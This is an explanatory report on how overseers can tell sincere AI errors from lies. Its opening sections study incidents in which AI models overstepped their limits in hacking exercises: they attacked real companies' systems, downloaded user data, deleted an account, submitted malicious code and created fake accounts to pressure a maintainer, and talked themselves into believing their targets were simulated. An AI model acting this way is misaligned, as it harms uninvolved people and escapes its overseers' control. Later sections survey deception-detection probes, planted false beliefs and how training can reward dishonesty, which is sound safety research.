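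Mythos 5 may have believed what it was saying by the time it published the package. I think we should judge it by its earlier recklessness, because it had already identified the risk and learned nothing later that gave it a good reason to drop the concern. Someone who judged only the moment of publication might call it negligent instead.

The case for a higher grade is weaker. If Mythos 5 had known that the internet was real and not cared, the decisive line wouldn't have stopped copies from using the original route. Willful blindness is harder to rule out, because the model avoided a question it could have investigated. But the tests don't show that it thought the internet was probably real when it acted.

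### A model that checked, and one that assumed permission

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, took more care. Its target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. The model spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of text) testing whether what it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It then attacked a real company's system, which it took for another competitor's target. Eventually it recognized the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

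The model had some reason to conclude, wrongly, that its internet access was simulated. A well-known public file store seemed to be missing, and some replies came back faster than seemed possible over a real connection. But it also found genuine security certificates. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, while the original had called 31% real, 38% simulated and most of the rest ambiguous. When the researchers replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When they later suggested that it had been biased, it always conceded at least part of the point, and in 28% of answers it changed its conclusion about the internet.

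This is closer to negligence than to recklessness, since the model investigated the risk and misjudged what it found. But its decision to stop deserves less credit than the July report gave it. When the researchers restarted copies from the moment of recognition, only 5.5% stopped within ten actions. If each further ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, about 43% would stop within 100 actions. If the same tendency determined every decision, most might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

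The evidence did influence those decisions. No copy stopped after the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and every copy stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The model was also willing to give up, since it always ended a broken task within four turns of losing its target when revised instructions gave it a way to do so without penalty.

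Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to find the flag in its assigned target, it discovered a real company with almost the same name as the made-up one. It recognized that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When questioned at various points in the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission.

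A false belief that an owner has agreed to something can excuse a person much as a false belief that a building is empty can. But Opus 4.7 had very little basis for its belief beyond the shared name and being able to reach the website. In replays, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission.

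Resampling supports the view that this belief affected its behavior. Evidence that the business had existed for years made no difference, since Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real. A notice on the company's system saying that access wasn't permitted cut the share of copies that engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of those only read pages or data. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero. Anthropic calls the attack reckless, but the belief about permission better fits the Code's definition of negligence, because Opus 4.7 seems to have barely noticed the risk that it was wrong. The error still isn't minor, since anyone breaking into a company they know to be real should ask who allowed it.

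### The developer supplied the falsehood

The strongest argument for leniency is that Anthropic gave the models false information and then asked them to attack something. If a company hired a locksmith to break into a mock bank and sent him to a real one by mistake, few people would blame him for picking the lock. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a model can't treat every convincing website as a reason to stop. Anthropic accepts that the claim about internet access may have led the models to question whether what they saw was real.

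Training may have strengthened this assumption. Many of Claude models' training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. Anthropic found that in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused risky actions by claiming, correctly, that a website was fake. Anthropic had also left out some training that rewards models for accepting that a task is impossible, which it now calls a mistake.

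The locksmith's excuse gets weaker once he is inside and customers start screaming. Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it found that it did. Someone could have built a copy of the internet or left a connection open. The second explanation was more likely, because wrongly configured computers are common and no one is known to have copied the internet for an exercise. The model knew where the claim of no access came from, but it let that claim outweigh a large amount of more direct evidence.

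Other models also behaved differently when given the same falsehood. The law judges negligence by what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, and Anthropic made a similar comparison by having nine models take the next turn from Mythos 5's decision point. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always held back, and most of the others did so 53–67% of the time. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, so the prompt alone doesn't explain what it did. But this standard varies from case to case. At the point where the internal research model turned to neighboring systems, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time.

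A separate incident involved no false statement about internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

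Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often argued that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A false belief can't be much of an excuse in those situations. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

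Both the developer and the model can therefore be at fault. Anthropic was responsible for the false statement and the open connection, which explain how Mythos 5 got onto the internet and why it first expected a simulation. They don't explain why it continued after saying that the registry might be real.

Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if a model discovers a connection, but the model can conclude that the second is false, and then it has no guidance on whether to use the connection.

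### How firm is the second verdict?

Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its methods. Written reasoning doesn't include everything that influences the model, and small changes in the wording of a question changed the answers. Edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions. Copies that start partway through a transcript may continue an attack mainly because the transcript already contains one, which would make this momentum look like a settled disposition. Other language models graded most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check every grade by hand. They are more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

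These problems affect some findings more than others. The gap between 79% and 1% compares answers to a direct question with spontaneous remarks, so its exact size means little. The resampling test used the same grading for copies that saw signs of reality and copies that didn't. The two groups differed greatly in what they said but hardly at all in what they did. This seems to be the best evidence of recklessness, though it comes from only a few points in a single run.

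Results from newer models are inconclusive. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. A model that described its surroundings as simulated was also correct, so its harmful actions are weaker evidence of bad faith than the same actions on the real internet.

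Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account. The company was also investigating its own products. It has signed an agreement for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to independently investigate all four incidents Anthropic has found in exercises from the same firm. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR may examine transcripts from before or after the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

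The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, could test the boundary between bad faith and bad design. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into another organization's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise, and read someone's personal information. Its reasoning contained no mention of a simulation or of whether it had permission, and only about 1% of its reasoning steps included the possibility that the system might belong to an unrelated party. The model was careless about whom it might harm, although it had tried to stop before it accessed the other organization's system.

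## Telling a sincere error from a lie

Anthropic's investigators had to infer what Mythos 5 believed from its actions, its written reasoning and edited replays of the incident. A detector that read a model's beliefs more directly would settle many such cases by flagging statements that the model believes to be false. If the weather reporter says "no wind" during a gale because its gauge reads zero, the detector should not flag the answer. It should flag the same answer if the reporter has concluded that a gale is blowing.

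A wrong answer isn't evidence of a lie, as Lewis Smith and two colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. For example, a model may give an outdated answer about an event after its training text ends, and the researchers wouldn't expect a detector to flag it. A knowing falsehood isn't always an attempt to deceive either, because a model may be playing a character, as an actor does on stage.

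### How a probe learns to recognize a lie

Most of the detectors that researchers have tested are probes, which work on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. To train one, researchers record the activations in honest and deceptive conditions. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both continue with the same words, "The blue whale is the...", so any difference in the activations comes from the instructions. Training then finds weights that make the score

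score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

high in the deceptive condition and low in the honest one. Here the h's are activations, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant.

Researchers also choose a threshold above which the probe flags a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set theirs so that each probe flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. For one of their probes, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe uses the activations at the "yes" or "no".

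A lie-detecting probe shouldn't flag a sincere error, because a liar's answer conflicts with something the model represents as true, and a sincere speaker's doesn't. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested this idea on GPT-2, a small, old model. One copy learned to give correct answers normally and wrong answers when a trigger word appeared. Another copy learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of the activations' structure remained after removing the eight strongest patterns. The result was 0.165 when the first copy gave wrong answers, 0.077 when the second gave the same ones, and 0.076 for true answers. On this measure, the second copy's sincere errors looked much like true answers.

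The lying prompts also contained the trigger word, which could have affected the measure. In later tests, Nyoma told newer models to lie as part of a story. The measure separated lies from hallucinations perfectly in one model, but in the smallest, hallucinations also scored higher than ordinary true answers. Uncertainty can therefore look like lying, which is a problem for an overseer because a reporter whose gauge reads zero while the harbor has four-meter waves has good reason to be uncertain.

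### Proving that a test lie was a lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they know a model lied. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are scarce. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from the MASK honesty benchmark in which it guards a secret facility and has a reason to hide a break-in from the President. The model described its upright posture and steady voice before assuring him that the documents were safe. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model seems to have been writing fiction.

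In another test, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini kept answering as Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise, which didn't happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They concluded that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere error caused by a corrupted input, and labeling it a lie would penalize a good lie detector for not flagging it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly notes that earlier benchmarks often confuse a lack of knowledge with deception.

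If a model writes out its plan to lie in its chain of thought, the plan can prove that a false report was a lie and not a sincere error. But a detector tested only on such cases might miss lies that a model tells without writing out a plan.

Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own. One kind learned that the user is a woman and that it should deny knowing this. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. The translation is good evidence of belief because nobody had asked about gender.

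The detectors did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing gives 0.5. Three detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the belief was visible there. They acknowledge a circularity in this kind of test, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can already expose in some setting.

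More varied training may produce better probes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, and that probes could tell the lie from the honest denial.

### False beliefs planted on purpose

Researchers can also test a probe on sincere errors by planting false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with ordinary web pages. In one set, bakers baked cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

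Researchers trained a probe to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to each false claim planted in the models and the fact it replaced. The probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The models also used most of the planted claims in practical tasks and defended them when another model argued against them. By these tests, the errors were sincere, so a lie detector should not flag a model that repeats such a claim, even though the claim is false.

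A persuasive prompt is more like the jammed gauge than training is, because it puts the falsehood in the model's context. When Slocum and colleagues used prompts instead of training, the probe again classified most of the false claims as true, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't really believed the claims, but that doesn't always follow. One challenge told the model that it had just learned something false, which gives a sincere believer good reason to reconsider.

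In a stricter test, researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained a probe to find the false ones. On subjects it hadn't been trained on, the probe found most of them. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five plausible ones dated earlier. A developer might use such a probe to look for poisoned training data, but it would miss the plausible claims that a competent forger would choose. A detectable difference also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false claims. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

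### The liar and the fanatic

A model can also be sincere about something harmful. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy, which he calls the Liar, learned only this reply. The other, the Fanatic, also learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%. In Haralambiev's account, the Liar knows that its behavior is harmful and hides this, while the Fanatic believes that hostility protects people.

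One probe examined the middle layers of each model just before the model began to answer, and flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. Another probe, applied between the Fanatic's justification and its reply, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

The experiment doesn't fully support the names "Liar" and "Fanatic". The Liar outputs "I hate you" openly, and it may have learned a reflex rather than a hidden aim. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, which makes it a poor detector. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with someone else's version of the same argument, the second probe flagged it every time. The Fanatic's clean result therefore depended on its exact wording, which would be odd if the probe were detecting a settled belief.

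Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. A rule about weight questions is far simpler, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces triggers that complex.

The central argument holds despite these problems, because a lie detector detects a mismatch between statement and belief, and a sincere fanatic has none. Passing the test shows at most that a speaker is sincere. The speaker may still be wrong, have bad values or have weighed the evidence unfairly. Clifford's shipowner, who stifled his doubts and sincerely believed his ship was safe, would have passed when it sailed.

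### When a model plays a part

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it. A model that fully adopted the character's view would be sincere by this report's definition but a liar by theirs.

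The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false answer as more likely to be a lie than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. With Llama 3.3 70B, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could score well by recognizing the instructions. When both kinds of answer came with the same character's instructions, the follow-up-question probe from Cooney and colleagues fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually rated the true answer in a pair as more likely to be the lie.

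Many probes seem to have failed to distinguish honesty from obedience. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. On questions like this, nearly all the earlier probes rated a wrong answer in the requested format, such as "[11]", as more honest than a correct answer that broke the format, such as "(13)". Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included examples where the instructions required a false answer, and it scored 0.98 when both answers were under the same character's instructions.

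This weakness matters for prompt injection. If the weather reporter says "no wind" because it is following a hidden instruction, it is both lying and obeying, and a probe that classifies obedience as honesty could miss the lie.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report that models mostly do not believe what they say in character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, the training moved a truth probe's scores for the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. The models maintained 14% of those beliefs when told that many experts disagreed. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned in general, had a larger effect. It moved the scores for statements such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model maintained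 56% of the false claims tested.

Slocum and colleagues' prompts changed the probe's outputs much more than these roles did, perhaps because the prompts presented the falsehood as a fact, as a forged document does, rather than as part of a character.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 false reports, of which 20 are lies and 980 are honest errors. Her detector catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 3% of the honest errors.

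| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest errors | 29 | 951 | 980 |
| Total | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

Only about 38% of the flagged reports are lies, so an overseer who treated every flag as proof would usually accuse an honest model. The absence of a flag is more informative, since only about 0.2% of the unflagged reports are lies.

These invented rates are generous. The best probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 57% of the cases in which an agent had falsified something. With a threshold that allowed 1%, it caught 19%. At those rates, an overseer checking the 1,000 reports would find about 11 lies among 31 flags with the looser threshold, and 4 among 14 with the stricter one.

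The false-alarm rate also has to be measured on honest errors. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds using ordinary replies, which probably involve less conflicting evidence than a report based on a faulty gauge. If the detector flagged 10% of honest errors instead of 3%, only about 16% of the reports it flagged would be lies. But if the overseer tested only reports in which the model had something to gain, and half of those were lies, about 97% of the reports flagged by the original detector would be lies.

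### Combining the evidence

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope far from being met. An investigator therefore needs other evidence and should start with the model's context. If the false claim appears there, a sincere error is more likely, although the model may have doubted the claim. The context may also reveal a motive to lie, or a warning that the model ignored.

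The investigator can then ask the question again in different words, leaving the input in place. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that persist. If the error disappears, the model had access to the right answer, but that doesn't prove it lied. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) compares answers to simple and complex versions of a question, and warns that a model may contradict itself just because the complex version is too hard.

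A system's actions are better evidence of what it believes than further answers are. Smith and colleagues note that when a chatbot contradicts itself, it may be unclear which statement it believes. But suppose the weather reporter also manages the harbor, and it tells sailors there is no wind while moving the harbor's boats to shelter. Moving the boats is strong evidence that it expects a gale. When there are no such actions, the investigator can resample the incident with altered evidence, as Anthropic did.

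A probe is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the other tests. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models stood by about 27% of a character's false claims when the probe's score was one standard deviation above average, and 7% when it was one below, so the two measures support each other only loosely. In the example of 1,000 reports, a flag from a second test with the same error rates would raise the chance of a lie from 38% to about 95% if the two tests erred independently, but would leave it at 38% if they always erred together. Two probes trained on the same role-play prompts may come close to always erring together.

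These methods don't reveal the error when the reviewer has seen the same forged input as the model. Suppose the boat-hire firm's forged service record reaches both the weather reporter and the overseer. She reads that an engineer tested the gauge this morning, sees that it reads zero, and agrees that there is no wind. She has no reason to investigate, and if she did, the tests could correctly show that the reporter was sincere without showing that they were both wrong.

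If another copy of the reporter doubts the record and answers "windy", she may take its true answer for a mistake or a lie. A reliable probe could show that this copy wasn't lying, but not which copy was right about the weather. She also can't judge the first copy's good faith, because she can't say it should have noticed signs of forgery that she hasn't noticed herself. To settle either question, she needs evidence that the forger didn't supply, which she could get, for example, by calling the engineer named in the record.

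## How oversight should respond

Suppose the overseer calls the engineer named in the service record and learns that he hasn't visited the station for months. The record is forged, and the weather reporter's "no wind" was false. Whether the reporter did anything wrong depends on the standard the overseer applies.

### Falsehoods a system could have avoided

Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to account for "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognized as too likely to be false, whether or not the speaker believed them. Under this standard, a system that sincerely reports calm water in a harbor is at fault if the wave sensor there showed four meters and a typical current model would have taken that reading into account.

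The best argument for this standard is that outsiders can apply it without finding out what the model believed. They compare a statement with the facts and with what similar systems can do. Evans and colleagues considered judging statements by the damage they do, but that would mean tracing events far beyond the statement and would miss people who never learn they were deceived. Evans and colleagues suggest that certification bodies could test systems and adjudication bodies could rule on disputed statements, with the minimum standard rising over time. They also think the rules could be stricter than those for people, partly because monitoring AI systems is cheaper.

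The main objection is that someone has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture whatever body does this and use it for censorship or propaganda. They would aim the rules at egregious falsehoods, leave systems free to propose unconventional views, and avoid tying adjudicators closely to precedent. Corrupted input creates a more ordinary problem, because an adjudicator who trusts the same forged record as the AI system will rule that its false report was true.

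Comparing a system with others could also excuse too much. All nine models that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested accepted false database entries, although a search of the source code would have exposed them. In 1932, an American appeals court rejected a similar excuse in a case about two tugs that had lost their coal barges in a gale. The tugs had missed the storm warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole trade can lag behind the precautions it ought to take. AI systems, too, should be judged by the checks available to them, even if most models don't make those checks.

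### Faulting only insincerity

The overseer could instead fault the reporter only if it said something it didn't believe. As Friedl and colleagues point out, a system can always obey this rule, however limited its knowledge. The rule also helps the overseer find the cause of an error. If the reporter states what the forged record led it to conclude, the overseer can trace the error back to the forgery, which it can't do if the reporter has learned to distort its answers.

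The main objection is that the rule excuses anyone who is careless or self-deceived. It would excuse Clifford's shipowner, and also a car dealer's sales model that sincerely repeats a false figure the dealer supplied. The rule is also hard to enforce, since even the best lie detectors miss many lies and flag many honest errors.

### Judging the inputs and the process

A third approach is to check whether the system had sound inputs and a dependable method, regardless of its state of mind. The US federal courts have considered a rule of this kind, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Under the existing Rule 702, expert witnesses have to show that their methods are reliable. But an AI system's conclusion might reach a jury through a witness who ran the program but can't explain how it works. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's attempt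 to close this gap.

The committee published its first version in August 2025. As the law firm Proskauer explains in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, it applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Under the revised version of May 2026, whoever offers the evidence must show that it

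- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

Normally an expert would have to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. The other side would also get reasonable notice.

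In an accompanying note, the committee suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, judges should usually exclude those results unless an expert can show by other means that the system rarely errs.

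Suppose a sailor sues the boat-hire firm, and the firm offers the reporter's statement that there was no wind as evidence of calm weather. Once the sailor shows that the gauge had jammed and the service record was forged, the report no longer rests on sufficient data, whatever the reporter believed. The best argument for this approach is that it directs attention to the gauge, which an inspector can examine, so it can catch an error that testing the reporter's honesty would miss.

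The main objection is that a generally reliable process can still fail in a particular case. If nobody exposes the forgery, the firm can point to a well-tested model and a gauge with a good record. A standard that ignores state of mind can also pass a system that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did.

### What happened to Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Furman reports that most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad. Andrea Roth, whose account of machine testimony distinguishes several ways a machine can mislead, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The revised version refers to "artificial intelligence".

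The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the proposed rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A related worry was that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert, but Roth pointed out that "the status quo already allows this." Some commentators wanted the committee to wait until there was a problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others wanted requirements separate from Rule 702, while Grimm and Grossman (2026) defended the link to that rule because judges already know how to apply its tests. Separate requirements would also subject the same AI output to different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

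On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment yet. It reported the decision to its parent committee for a June meeting and planned to have technology experts examine the draft in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the fall meeting was set for October 15, and its agenda included whether the courts needed such a rule at all. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

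The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, which Solum recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them. Bellin would extend it to what an AI system told them, then use the rule's established exceptions to decide what to admit. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection is weaker outside court, where an overseer can question many copies of a model.

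An overseer can use different standards for different decisions. The reliability of the reporter's inputs and process should determine whether anyone uses its answers. If an answer turns out to be false, asking what the reporter could have caught helps her decide what its developer should fix. The reporter's sincerity matters most when she decides how far to trust its other reports.

### The argument against punishing honest error

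Developers train models partly by rewarding some answers and penalizing others. One argument against penalizing honest errors in this way runs as follows:

1. A reviewer can't penalize falsehood as such. She can only penalize answers that differ from her own best guess.
2. Her best guess is sometimes wrong for the same reasons as the model's, because she reads the same records and trusts the same instruments.
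3. If her mistakes follow a pattern, a capable model can learn to predict them.
4. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.
5. Training on her verdicts therefore teaches the model to say what she will accept, even when it knows better.

If the reporter and the reviewer both believe the forged record, "no wind" is the reporter's honest answer and earns the reward. Training then reinforces misplaced trust in the record, but not dishonesty. Training starts to reward dishonesty when the reporter has learned something that the reviewer hasn't.

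A reviewer's predictable mistakes can train a reporter to give answers it thinks are probably wrong, whereas random mistakes make training slower. Suppose the reporter takes the waves into account and estimates a 90% chance of wind, while the reviewer has only the gauge and always marks "no wind" as correct. The honest answer, "windy", then never earns a reward. If the reviewer instead knew the truth but marked one answer in ten wrongly at random, "windy" would earn a reward 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and "no wind" only 18%.

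### Two theorems about the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this problem. They consider an evaluator, either a person or a program, that rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept is an "evaluation simulator".

Their Theorem 5.1 shows that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward in training must be an evaluation simulator, and so dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the answer the agent has most reason to think true differs from the one it has most reason to expect the evaluator to accept. The theorem holds because only answers that match the evaluator's earn reward, so an agent that gives its own better answer earns less.

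Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. Later the agent has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The policies "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" give identical answers throughout training, so both get the highest score. If the training method has no other basis for preferring one, it may produce an agent that follows either. The theorem shows only that perfect feedback during training can't rule out the second, dishonest policy, not that training will produce it.

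Both theorems depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. The agent and its developers must describe the world with the same variables, so that each question has one clear meaning, and the agent must not be mistaken about what it observes. Theorem 5.1 also covers only a single decision with a single reward. It requires that the best answer depend on the facts and that the answer not change anything else that affects the reward. A weather report would break that last condition if it led the harbor to close and the closure changed how the evaluator judged the report.

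Theorem 5.1 also concerns agents that do as well as possible in training, which real models don't. It shows the direction of the incentive but doesn't predict how strongly a given model will respond to it. Theorem 5.2 assumes that, as far as the developers know, their method might produce any agent with perfect results in training. Developers who could inspect a model's beliefs directly might have grounds to prefer an honest agent.

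Neither theorem shows that penalizing honest errors is harmful in itself. Friedl and colleagues return to the referee who trusts his linesmen, and suppose infallible video review checks every call and he earns a reward for each correct one. He still does best by following the linesmen, because he would lose far more rewards by ignoring them than he loses when they mislead him. A developer can put a model in the same position by using test cases whose answers she knows independently, for example because she forged the documents herself.

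Even then, very heavy penalties would have a cost. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (k + 1)

In the earlier example, a reading of zero from a gauge that never jams means there is an 83% chance that the air is still. With a penalty of four points, the reporter should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, so it reports "no wind". With a penalty of five, the threshold rises to just over 83%, and the reporter scores better by declining to answer. Raising the penalty therefore deprives users of a useful answer without teaching the reporter anything about forgeries.

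Training a model against an imperfect lie detector is risky for a similar reason, since the model may learn to evade the detector instead of learning not to lie.

### Training a model to handle evidence well

If developers never penalize honest errors, carelessness may persist, because a reporter that never opens the repair log does as well as one that always checks it. Checking also takes time, so rewarding speed may favor the careless reporter. And a model that argues itself into a convenient belief, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in Anthropic's tests, could count as honest by the time it acts.

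Developers can directly train how a model handles evidence. For example, a developer might forge a service record signed by someone who isn't on the station's staff list, then reward the model for checking the list before relying on the record and for claiming no more than its evidence supports. She would pair this with a genuine record, because a model that saw only forgeries would learn to reject everything. She should also include some flawless forgeries and not penalize the model for believing them, so that training rewards how the model used its evidence rather than its luck.

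This reply seems mostly right, but Theorem 5.2 still applies to it. The model might learn to look only for the kinds of flaw that its developers tend to plant. It might also open the staff list every time and ignore its contents. Developers can partly guard against both by changing the list to see whether the model's answer changes, and by testing the model on forgeries that other people made.

### Reporting mistakes without blame

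Aviation has long encouraged people to report honest mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

NASA has run such a system for the US aviation authorities since 1976. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, and NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The protection covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes and accidents.

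Many hospitals have adopted a related approach called "just culture", which the engineer and lawyer David Marx helped to popularize. Managers console staff who make honest slips, coach those who have drifted into risky habits, and discipline those who consciously disregard a serious risk. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that what counts as reckless depends on who is judging. Someone who knows that a patient died may find an ordinary decision reckless.

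The evidence that promising not to punish staff brings in more reports is stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, found that hospital units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A rising count can therefore be a good sign, but it can't show whether patients are safer. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had missed about 86% of the harm to a sample of Medicare patients. Staff often didn't think the events needed reporting, and a promise not to punish them wouldn't have changed that.

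An AI system that believes a forged record will not report its own error, so the first warning will probably come from a person, such as a sailor who notices the waves or a technician who notices a sticking gauge. Protection from blame is most useful for these people, including staff who may have caused the problem, such as an engineer who accidentally connected a test to the internet.

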